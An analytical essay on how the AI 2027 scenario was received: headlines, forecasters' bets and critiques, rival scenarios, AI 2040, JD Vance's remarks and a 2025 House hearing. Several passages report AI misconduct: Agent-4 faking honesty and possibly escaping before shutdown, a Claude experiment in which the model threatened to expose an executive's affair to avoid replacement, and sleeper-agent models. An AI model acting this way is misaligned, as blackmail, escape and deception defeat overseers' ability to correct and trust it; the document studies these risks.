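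The complaint is wrong as a description of the coverage in general. Roose, who hosts one of the podcasts Marcus named, had printed Farhadi's criticism and his own doubts on the first day. Douthat spent a good part of his conversation with Kokotajlo arguing about the speed of change, and Bender and Hanna, Philip and Silver all objected in public before Marcus's review came out. But the critics mostly lacked an equally large audience for a full reply. Farhadi, for example, had one sentence in Roose's column, compared with Kokotajlo's hour with Douthat.

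### What the headlines stressed

Most people who come across a news story see only its headline. Twelve headlines from April to August 2025 give some idea of what they would have learned about AI 2027. Besides those already mentioned, the twelve include The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* and a column in a Des Moines paper, Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025). The other two followed the BBC film: the BBC's own article in West African Pidgin, *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, and a story in India's Free Press Journal, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*

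| Main stress | Headlines | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A date or deadline | The Douthat transcript; the Douthat newsletter | 2 |
| Extinction or apocalypse | The Douthat podcast; the BBC World Service film | 2 |
| Both | The Week; Cityview; BBC Pidgin; Free Press Journal | 4 |
| The race with China | None | 0 |
| Jobs | None | 0 |
| None of these | Roose's column; its reprint in Kochi; Vox; the BBC's technology programme | 4 |

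The sample is small, and nine of the twelve originated with The New York Times or the BBC, so a few editors strongly influenced it. Still, China's absence is striking, because the race with DeepCent drives the plot and Roose mentioned Chinese spies in his first paragraph. Jobs appear only in the subheading of the Douthat transcript, although he spent more time on jobs and the economy than on the arms race.

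Dates also changed as the story passed between outlets. Cityview's headline gives the right year for the race ending but presents that ending as the prediction. In the transcript of BBC World Service's *AI2027*, the presenter puts extinction within five years of 2027, while the text below the video puts it within a decade. The Free Press Journal made this 2037, apparently by adding ten years to 2027. The Pidgin headline has AI destroying people in 2027 itself. By January 2026, the authors had moved their dates later, and the website eWeek had published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026).

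## Replies from forecasters and later scenarios

Headline writers focused most on the apocalypse, while AI forecasters argued about particular steps leading to it. AI 2027 offered money for bets, corrections and rival scenarios, and some forecasters took up the offer.

### The bets

A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that many sceptics had offered bets and that they had agreed terms for two.

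Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder stage by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Kulveit will pay $800 if AI 2027 has done at least as well by April 2028, and will receive $100 if it hasn't. The judges will come from a list of three people, including the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the three best AI systems of the day.

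If p is the chance that AI 2027 matches the older post, the authors' side has an expected gain of 800p − 100(1 − p) dollars, or 900p − 100. This is positive when p is above one in nine, about 11%. At a 20% chance, they would gain $80 on average, and at 5% they would lose $55. Kulveit's expected gain is the reverse, so the bet suits him only if he puts the chance below one in nine. In Basch's bet, the authors need a better than 50% chance of winning to have a positive expected gain.

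Kokotajlo could therefore accept Kulveit's bet while expecting to lose it. The colleague who wrote the round-up thought even these terms were bad, and complained that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, the complaint implies that the colleague put the chance of winning below one in nine, but it was partly a joke, and the 2021 post set a high standard. In mid-2026 the team estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That leaves the bet open, because the judges must compare the accuracy of the two stories and not just their speed.

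Basch's bet was harder for the authors to justify. The timelines supplement gave overall median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the superhuman coder, so an even bet on 2028 was reasonable only under the earliest forecast. A similar milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project reported that early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, which would make him a narrow favourite to win the bet by his own estimate.

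The team soon grew bored with the bets it was offered, most of which came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if the explosion did happen, which would have tested the later part of the story separately from its dates.

### One leading company or several

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI published his *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own views and not the institute's. He agreed with *AI 2027* that there was a strong chance of AI effectively killing everyone within about six years, and he thought the loss of control was most likely to happen in 2028. But he thought the scenario was wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of three months or more over its American competitors.

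Harms argued that knowledge leaks too easily for one company to stay ahead. Researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He called these "slipstream effects" and pointed out that OpenAI had once been the clear leader and no longer was. He also expected companies to keep releasing their best models, because they need to attract staff and investors. If OpenAI kept a model like Agent-2 to itself, he argued, Google DeepMind would soon launch something comparable.

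Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large one. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival two months behind lacks more than eight years of progress at the old speed. This answers the complaint that the lead is too short to matter, but not the point about leaks, since a rival who learns the leader's methods doesn't have to rediscover them. The reply works only if OpenBrain can keep its secrets for most of a year, but in the story Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February.

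Harms also could not see why Agent-4 would wait for the committee to shut it down. He wrote that it would have read AI 2027 and would arrange its escape in advance. Wei Dai, a forum commenter, asked why Agent-4 didn't fight back once researchers had caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had considered before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, that an escape attempt would be very risky, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. He also said that readers could treat it as an objection to the slowdown ending, because Agent-4 gets its way in the race ending. This concession makes the slowdown ending, in which humanity survives, the less plausible of the two. Harms had already called that ending an exercise in hope.

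### Can AI speed up its own research that much?

Steve Newman, who had reviewed the scenario before publication, went through the takeoff supplement's arithmetic. The supplement estimates how long humans would take to get from each stage to the next without AI help or more computing power, then divides by how much AI speeds up the work. The last column below is a rough calculation from the medians, using the speed-up at the start of each step:

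| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up at the start | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

More than a century of work is done in under two years. The supplement's estimate is even shorter, about a year, because the speed-up keeps growing during each step.

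Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), objected that almost every part of research would have to speed up for AI 2027's forecast to hold. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job you can't accelerate limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work still takes as long as before, the job can go at most 100 times faster. A 250-fold speed-up allows at most 0.4% of the original work to stay at human speed. Newman listed tasks that might be hard to automate, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, and judging a model's output on subjective questions.

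The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher who had reviewed the scenario. Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher, as the supplement defines it, is better than the best humans at every task in AI research, including whichever task would otherwise hold up the research. He thought the serious bottleneck was computing power for experiments. He guessed that the best researchers get about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing as the median employee at an AI company. An AI that surpassed the best human by twice that gap would get 10 × 10 = 100 times as much as that human. He admitted it was uncertain whether research judgment could improve that far.

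Newman accepted the correction. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew his argument based on Amdahl's law and said he had read the milestones too narrowly. But he added that under the broad definition, a superhuman AI researcher must be better than people at nearly everything, so companies will probably need longer to build one and will have to do it without its help. He still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks whose results no one can easily check.

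Lifland had argued that the skills needed for long research projects would transfer to other fields. He admitted that the supplement did not justify this thoroughly because the team "didn't get around to it". One author also conceded that forecasts of this kind probably suffer from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. But one of the model's builders had previously erred by expecting AI too late, and recalled that their median for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years.

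Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought that AI's success would slow its progress. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, he compared it to a self-regulating system in which the faster AI spreads, the more friction it creates, and the friction slows development. He described three kinds of friction. Research companies become slower and more bureaucratic when they suddenly serve huge numbers of customers. Customers use computing power that researchers need, and decisions made years before had mostly fixed the supply for 2027. People who lose their jobs or feel that AI has taken something from them vote for politicians who promise to stop it.

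Leicht thought falling prices would not offset the growth in demand for computing power, partly because people with important work to do will pay for the most powerful model. If an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power.

AI 2027 largely avoids these frictions by keeping the fastest progress inside OpenBrain, before most of the public can use its best models. Leicht anticipated this answer and argued that companies will soon need investments equal to a sizable part of a large country's economy, and that investors will first want to see AI earning money in the real world. The authors thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the one year the explosion takes. They cited Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion but had never made a product.

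That example shows investors' patience, but a valuation is not cash a company can spend, and $30 billion is small next to the sums Leicht had in mind. The length of the explosion matters more. Companies might raise money on promises for a year but hardly for five, so anyone who accepts Newman's remaining doubts has more reason to accept Leicht's. Leicht himself said his model might not persuade readers convinced by the case for a software-driven explosion.

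### A curve that ignored its starting point

Peter Johnson found a more technical problem in the timelines supplement. One of its methods extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, then 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. On this curve, AI will be able to do tasks of any length within three and a half years, regardless of what it can do today.

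The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes four months. The goal in each case is a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, about a working year:

| Longest task AI can do at the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling four months |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 27 months | 44 months |
| One minute | 33 months | 67 months |
| One second | 36 months | 91 months |
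| One thousandth of a second | 39 months | 131 months |

On the first curve, making the AI 3.6 million times worse at the start delays the result by only a year. Johnson complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. In the full model, the assumption that AI speeds up its own research further shortens the time to AGI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that their curve was "quick-and-dirty" and that they should have made clearer how much it influenced their results. They replied that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because the evidence for accelerating growth comes from recent AI systems. They had also relied more on a second method, which estimated the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. Their point about the sloth is fair, but Johnson had also shown that the measured ability of current AI had little effect on this part of the forecast. It depended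 mostly on the 10% assumption, though some readers may have thought it extended an existing trend.

A physicist who writes as titotal published a longer critique of the same model in June 2025 and found a bug in its code. AI Futures Project said in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. With all the corrections and Lifland's settings, the median in the trend-extension method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

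The team called this a substantial change but rejected titotal's description of the model as bad. They said errors this large were normal in a young field, and that a rough model combined with judgment was better than judgment alone. They decided they had given accelerating growth too little weight. They reasoned that AI better than people at everything could do any task a person can, however long it takes, and that only an accelerating curve reaches that point in a finite time. They also argued that planning a two-thousand-year project takes much the same skills as planning a thousand-year one, so the later doublings should be easier. These arguments support some eventual acceleration, but they do not show that it has already begun or that 10% is the right rate.

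### Rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project named three scenarios older than AI 2027 on its website as examples that would have earned the $2,500 prize, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Titotal entered the contest with "Slopworld", although he said it was not a forecast.

The most direct reply was *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* (2025), by a LessWrong member called Yitzi. It borrows OpenBrain, DeepCent and the dated headings from AI 2027 and accepts most of its technical assumptions. But in this scenario a trade war causes a depression, AI companies collapse, and OpenBrain can afford only four times as much computing power as the year before. Late in 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacing it will take more than four years, so AI progress has nearly stopped by the end of 2027.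 Yitzi called the scenario optimistic only because superhuman AI does not arrive by 2030, and he did not think it was the most likely future.

One of his departures from AI 2027 concerns how much copies of an AI model speed up research. In his scenario, DeepCent runs thousands of copies of its best model, but they think so similarly that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues, and research goes only three times faster. In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-3 are equal to 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times normal speed.

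Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that such shocks could happen, and used them to explain why their median date was later than their most likely one. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in a story made of the most likely next steps. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while the chance of all three is 0.3³, or just under 3%. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too, which would make Yitzi's combination more likely than 3%. Harms made the same point, calling AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth", and predicted that readers would later blame the authors for being too fast.

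Some shocks would have little effect. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs might make an advanced data centre 15–17% more expensive. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest models was growing fourfold every year. At that rate, a 17% setback would delay that growth by about six weeks.

### A scenario on Wall Street

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word story written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. The AI does what its owners want, and the disaster comes from job losses, which headlines about AI 2027 had mostly omitted.

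The next day share prices fell, including those of many companies in the story:

| Shares | Fall on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% |
| A fund of software companies | 4.8% |
| IBM | 13%, its worst day since 2000 |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler | More than 9% each |
| American Express and DoorDash | More than 6.5% each |
| KKR and Blackstone | At least 6% each |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo | At least 4% each |

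Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. Other news contributed too. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, also mentioned uncertainty over trade policy. Anthropic had just announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and The Edge Singapore connected IBM's fall to this news. The fall in the shares of payment, delivery and private equity companies is better evidence of Citrini's influence, because these companies are in quite different businesses and The Edge Singapore noted that the report had named many of them. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a rebuttal based on current economic data, which Fortune (2026) covered.

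Citrini's scenario is very close to AI 2027 in form, with a near date, precise figures and a chain of consequences. But in the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* quotes, Citrini's writers do not name AI 2027 as a model. They credit the investor Alap Shah with the question behind the story, and say that it is a scenario, not a prediction or "AI doomer fan-fiction". They may have had AI 2027 in mind when they used that phrase, but it fits plenty of other writing. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that Citrini copied AI 2027, though AI 2027 may have made editors and investors more receptive to this kind of story.

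### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project released its second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), on 9 July 2026 and called it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in his podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which she and Cox wrote up. Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. AI companies should publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that no small group controls all the powerful AI. Finally, the slowdown should be reversible. If the deal collapses, the countries would destroy the data centres built under it, because the extra computing power would make a new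 race even faster.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. The authors think this is possible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect. They expect the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion.

AI 2040 describes the slower, good ending that the team could not make realistic enough for AI 2027. They were able to write it once they no longer had to expect it to happen. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimated a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

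AI 2040's launch looks quieter than AI 2027's. Axios' *First look* ran a short article on AI 2040, which introduced its authors by mentioning AI 2027 and the fact that Vance had read it. 80,000 Hours followed with its interview at the end of July. AI 2027's success had clearly helped AI 2040 get attention, but it is harder to win support for an international agreement than to draw attention with a frightening date.

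Much of the serious criticism of AI 2027 concerned how fast it expected AI to advance, which time will eventually settle, but AI 2040 also raised political questions. Under its launch post, the commenter Csaba Tóth praised the detail but doubted the politics. He thought AI 2040 assumed that American leaders would come to see AI as the AI safety community does, and asked why a government that did so would leave superintelligence in private hands instead of taking over the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

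## Vice President Vance's reading of the scenario

Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027 by 21 May 2025, seven weeks after its publication, when he mentioned it in a single sentence on Ross Douthat's New York Times podcast. People who follow the scenario disagree about what he learned from it.

### The conversation in Rome

Vance was in Rome for the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, and Douthat interviewed him at the US Embassy to the Vatican after Vance had met the Pope. The episode, Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), lasts 66 minutes and is mostly about religion, deportations and tariffs. The chapter on Vance's worries about AI lasts about four and a half minutes. A long excerpt that ran in Australia, Douthat's *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*, leaves AI out.

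Douthat raised the subject of AI by talking about the Pope, who had named himself after Leo XIII, the pope of the industrial era, and was thinking about a Catholic response to AI. He asked how likely AI was to cause an economic revolution while Trump and Vance were in office. He then mentioned that his last guest, Kokotajlo, had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom", and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale, but on the cultural scale". Vance did not mention extinction in his answer, but Douthat had asked about cultural downsides, so the omission doesn't show that Vance had missed that part of the scenario.

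Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said that people had once expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than before, doing more productive work. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and spend their time on the last mile of delivery. Douthat pointed out that this assumed slower change than current predictions did. Vance agreed, so he evidently did not accept the speed of change described in AI 2027.

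Vance worried much more about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young people were already dating less, a trend he had discussed with the Pope that day. He feared that teenagers who got a dopamine rush from chatbots would then find other people unsatisfying. He also thought the world might soon have no cybersecurity, leaving bank accounts unsafe, and that AI might disrupt communications from space. He then said he was worried about "this stuff" and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist.

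Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, and suggested that "the arms race component" might make pausing hard. Vance said he did not know. He added that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then returned to the Pope, saying that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he prayed Leo would take the opportunity.

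Vance did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027, because Kokotajlo had appeared on the programme to discuss it six days earlier. Vance did not say when or how closely he had read it, or whether he found it convincing.

### What later accounts made of it

The 80,000 Hours film plays a clip of Vance saying that he is worried about this stuff and has read the paper. He does say the two sentences together in the interview, but he had been talking about chatbots, bank accounts and satellites. Viewers of the film have just heard about superhuman AI, so they will naturally think that this is what worries him.

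Written accounts also differ. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's January 2026 article under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and TechCentral.ie, a technology site, covered the story in similar words. The table compares these and three other accounts with the transcript.

| Account | What Vance did, by this account | How it compares with the transcript |
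|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Appeared to reference" AI 2027 when discussing the arms race with China | He did refer to it, but just before the arms race came up |
| TechCentral.ie | The same, in contrast to people who dismissed the scenario | He neither endorsed nor dismissed it |
| Axios | Read it | Accurate |
| Rodriguez and Cox | Was one of millions who read it | Accurate about Vance |
| An online encyclopedia's entry on the AI Futures Project | Reportedly read it and referred to its warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI | He had one conversation, with a journalist, and mentioned neither a warning from the scenario nor coordination |

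The Guardian's article was too cautious, but the encyclopedia entry that cites it goes much too far. The article has Vance discussing an arms race, which is nearly the opposite of the coordination described in the entry. An editor may have been trying to paraphrase "arms race with China" in more neutral language. Readers who rely on the entry will think Vance used AI 2027 in diplomacy, but the interview contains no evidence of that.

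### A lesson about beating China?

In an online debate, SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, cited Vance's answer as evidence that the scenario had backfired. If AI 2027 was meant to make the White House's point man on AI take a pause seriously, Gyges argued, it had failed completely, because Vance came away thinking a pause might help China win. Gyges blamed the writing, saying that the race with a Chinese company drives the plot and the thriller overwhelms the argument about safety. In the story only American AI has a chance of turning out well, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal. Gyges thought that officials choosing between a pause and beating China would reject the pause every time.

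Another participant found this uncharitable. Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and officials usually thought about AI much as they thought about drones. Given that, it was a big achievement for any piece of writing if a vice president treated a pause as conceivable and reasonably asked whether China would join.

A third participant, who signs as S.K., pointed out that China does not pause in either ending, yet the United States comes out ahead in the one where it slows down. So AI 2027 does not depict what Vance feared, which was that China would use AI to dominate Americans after they paused. Vance could still reasonably doubt that a real pause would go as well as the fictional one, which needs a good deal of luck. But S.K. worried that the scenario's partial success with Vance might be worse than a failure if he remembered the race and not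 the reason for slowing down.

Both sides read too much into Vance's answer, which lasted a few seconds. Douthat was the one who brought up the pause and the arms race, so a politician who had never heard of AI 2027 could have given the same answer. "I don't know" may show an open mind, but politicians also say it to avoid committing themselves.

Better evidence would show whether Vance's views changed after he read the scenario. On Gyges's interpretation, he became more preoccupied with China, while on the hopeful one he became more open to slowing down. Notes or testimony from his staff about what he asked for after reading it would help. So would a speech in which he raised, without a prompt, an idea central to AI 2027, such as AI that automates its own research or deceives its overseers. A Chinese offer to pause under reliable inspections would test his sincerity, because it should remove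 his objection if his only concern is that China might not join.

### Before he read it

Vance had already made his views on China and regulation clear in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. But Vance also said that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

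The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. KAWC (2025), an Arizona public radio station, reported that China signed it. A White House official said it would be inappropriate to sign before Trump had his own AI plan. The declaration was not an agreement to pause, so the refusal is only weak evidence of whether Chinese participation matters to the administration.

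In a speech the next month, Vance said that Americans shouldn't fear productive new technologies and should "seek to dominate them". AI 2027 had not yet come out, so it can't have given him the idea that AI is a contest America must win, although it may have strengthened that idea. This is a serious problem for Gyges's interpretation. The hopeful interpretation has a problem too, because nobody seems to have asked Vance about a pause before May 2025, so his answer then can't be compared with an earlier one.

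### September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay arguing that the AI industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Vance told reporters on 14 September that Americans should not be "scared of anything". He found it a little weird that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

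Vance had voiced almost the same suspicion in Paris nineteen months earlier. His public position on whether to trust companies that ask for rules was the same before and after he read AI 2027.

Vance still had China in mind. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks and kept the United States ahead of China. A joint slowdown that froze the American lead could meet the second condition, but the plan in AI 2040 would not, because it lets other countries catch up.

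A joint slowdown was at least under discussion. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continues "Don't count them out either", reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Vance could have answered Amodei by saying that America would slow down if China did. Instead, he questioned the companies' motives, which suggests that China was not his only objection.

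His remarks that month are a poor guide to his private opinion, however, because he could hardly have disagreed with Trump in public. On the same day, Trump called the concerns about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit it part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

At the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, Vance complained of "doomerism" about superintelligence and said many Americans imagined Skynet and killer robots. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* also reported his warning that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. His objection to picturing killer robots could be consistent with AI 2027, since the AIs in its race ending spend years making themselves useful and trusted before they kill anyone. But Vance talked about hackers, not that danger.

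### Faith, jobs and a model that could hack

Vance's Catholicism explains more of what he says about AI than AI 2027 does. In May 2026, he predicted that Pope Leo's forthcoming encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI and human dignity, *Magnifica Humanitas*, would be "a very, very important document" (Colsy, 2026). After it came out a week later, he told NBC News that it sounded "very profound", but that he had read only "bits and pieces" (OSV News, 2026). His willingness to admit this is a small reason to believe him when he says he read AI 2027.

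He also told NBC that AI raised profound questions about relationships, work and war, and that the Church was best placed to lead on them. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet* quoted him at length and contrasted the Pope's influence with that of Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who helped launch Vance's political career. Thiel had reportedly told Vance to ignore the Pope's moral advice, including on AI. Vance's answer to NBC was close to what he had said in Rome a year earlier, and he developed the same theme on a Christian podcast. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he spoke there of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, objected to a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". None of this resembles AI 2027, which warns about what AI could do to people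 who lose control of it and says little about its effect on marriage.

His tone on jobs changed more. By 2026 he was warning that if AI's wealth went to a small part of society the result would be communism, and that workers needed a seat at the table. He called a "hyper-monopolist" that dominated AI and influenced the government the biggest risk of all, according to the headlines in *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, from the financial news feed Newsquawk. This sounds more like AI 2027, in which one company pulls ahead of the rest and a small committee ends up controlling superintelligence. But in the same remarks he regretted that the government had not used antitrust law against the big technology companies in the 2000s, so he may simply have been applying an old complaint to AI.

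Vance, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, also had votes to consider. Platformer reported that public anger over data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. He had looked at pro-union legislation but not pushed for any. A notice of The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who was not surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on jobs, since no other country seemed to have a well-thought-out one either.

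The administration's clearest change of course came after Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to a new model, Mythos, in spring 2026. Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer, officials who had mocked safety testing began to discuss a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. But by late May, Gizmodo reported, Trump had dropped an executive order on AI models at the industry's request.

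Vance was already worried about cybersecurity when he was in Rome, almost a year before Mythos. AI 2027 may have contributed to that worry, since its AIs are expert hackers, but any security briefing could have done the same. Officials did not change course during the year in which they could read about such AIs, but they began to reconsider within weeks of seeing a real one.

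## Congress and policy groups in Washington

Vance said publicly that he had read AI 2027. Members of Congress have often sounded as if they had read it too, but they credited other people in the hearing and the bill that most resemble it.

Congress was already hearing about AGI when the scenario came out. On 25 March 2025, nine days before publication, Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, asked a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee to imagine that an AI company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre 2025). In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-3 together do about as much work as 1.5 million top programmers at normal speed. Mitre may have seen a draft, since more than 100 people gave feedback on the scenario, but people who studied AI could have picked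 up the idea in many other places. A politician who later talked about huge numbers of AI programmers could have got the idea from RAND as easily as from AI 2027.

### Launch-day advocacy and role-playing

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) on the day AI 2027 came out. It retold the scenario up to the point where governments and companies must decide whether to pause, and left out both endings. The group called AI 2027 "a timeline we need to take seriously" and asked the government to start national security audits of the most advanced AI systems.

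This use is direct and documented, but it is poor evidence that AI 2027 changed anyone's mind. The group had already asked the Trump administration for the same audits, and AI 2027 gave it a timely reason to repeat the request. It also argued that the United States must deal with the risks whether superintelligence comes in one year or ten, so its case did not depend on the date. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, had founded the group. The statement mentions that a former OpenAI researcher was among the authors, but not Larsen's connection.

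Kokotajlo and colleagues also used tabletop exercises, in which players have to respond to events and to each other's moves. This is more demanding than reading in AI 2027 that the committee voted 6–4 on Agent-4, because a player in the committee's position has to choose without knowing what the rival company or the AI will do next.

The exercises are hard to count as evidence of AI 2027's influence. AI 2027 drew on them, so some players helped to shape the scenario before it was published. Players who come away alarmed may also be reacting to the organisers' assumptions about how quickly AI improves, which the exercises cannot test. A player who later changed a policy or a budget and said that the exercise was the reason would be better evidence.

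### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after the scenario came out, the House select committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall, who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Several members talked about AGI escaping human control, which was unusual for Congress. But the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), does not mention AI 2027, its authors or the AI Futures Project.

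Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said came from The Matrix, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He also displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". He said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans.

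The AI commentator thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that this was common sense but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either thing. In AI 2027, OpenBrain already has a written rule that its models must be honest, but Agent-4 only appears to follow it. A law requiring alignment would have the same problem unless regulators could reliably check for it.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic had given its model Claude a job at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose the affair. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had shown such "sleeper agents"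 to be possible. He added that one of its teams would need about a month to test a model for them, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She ran out of time and asked for written answers.

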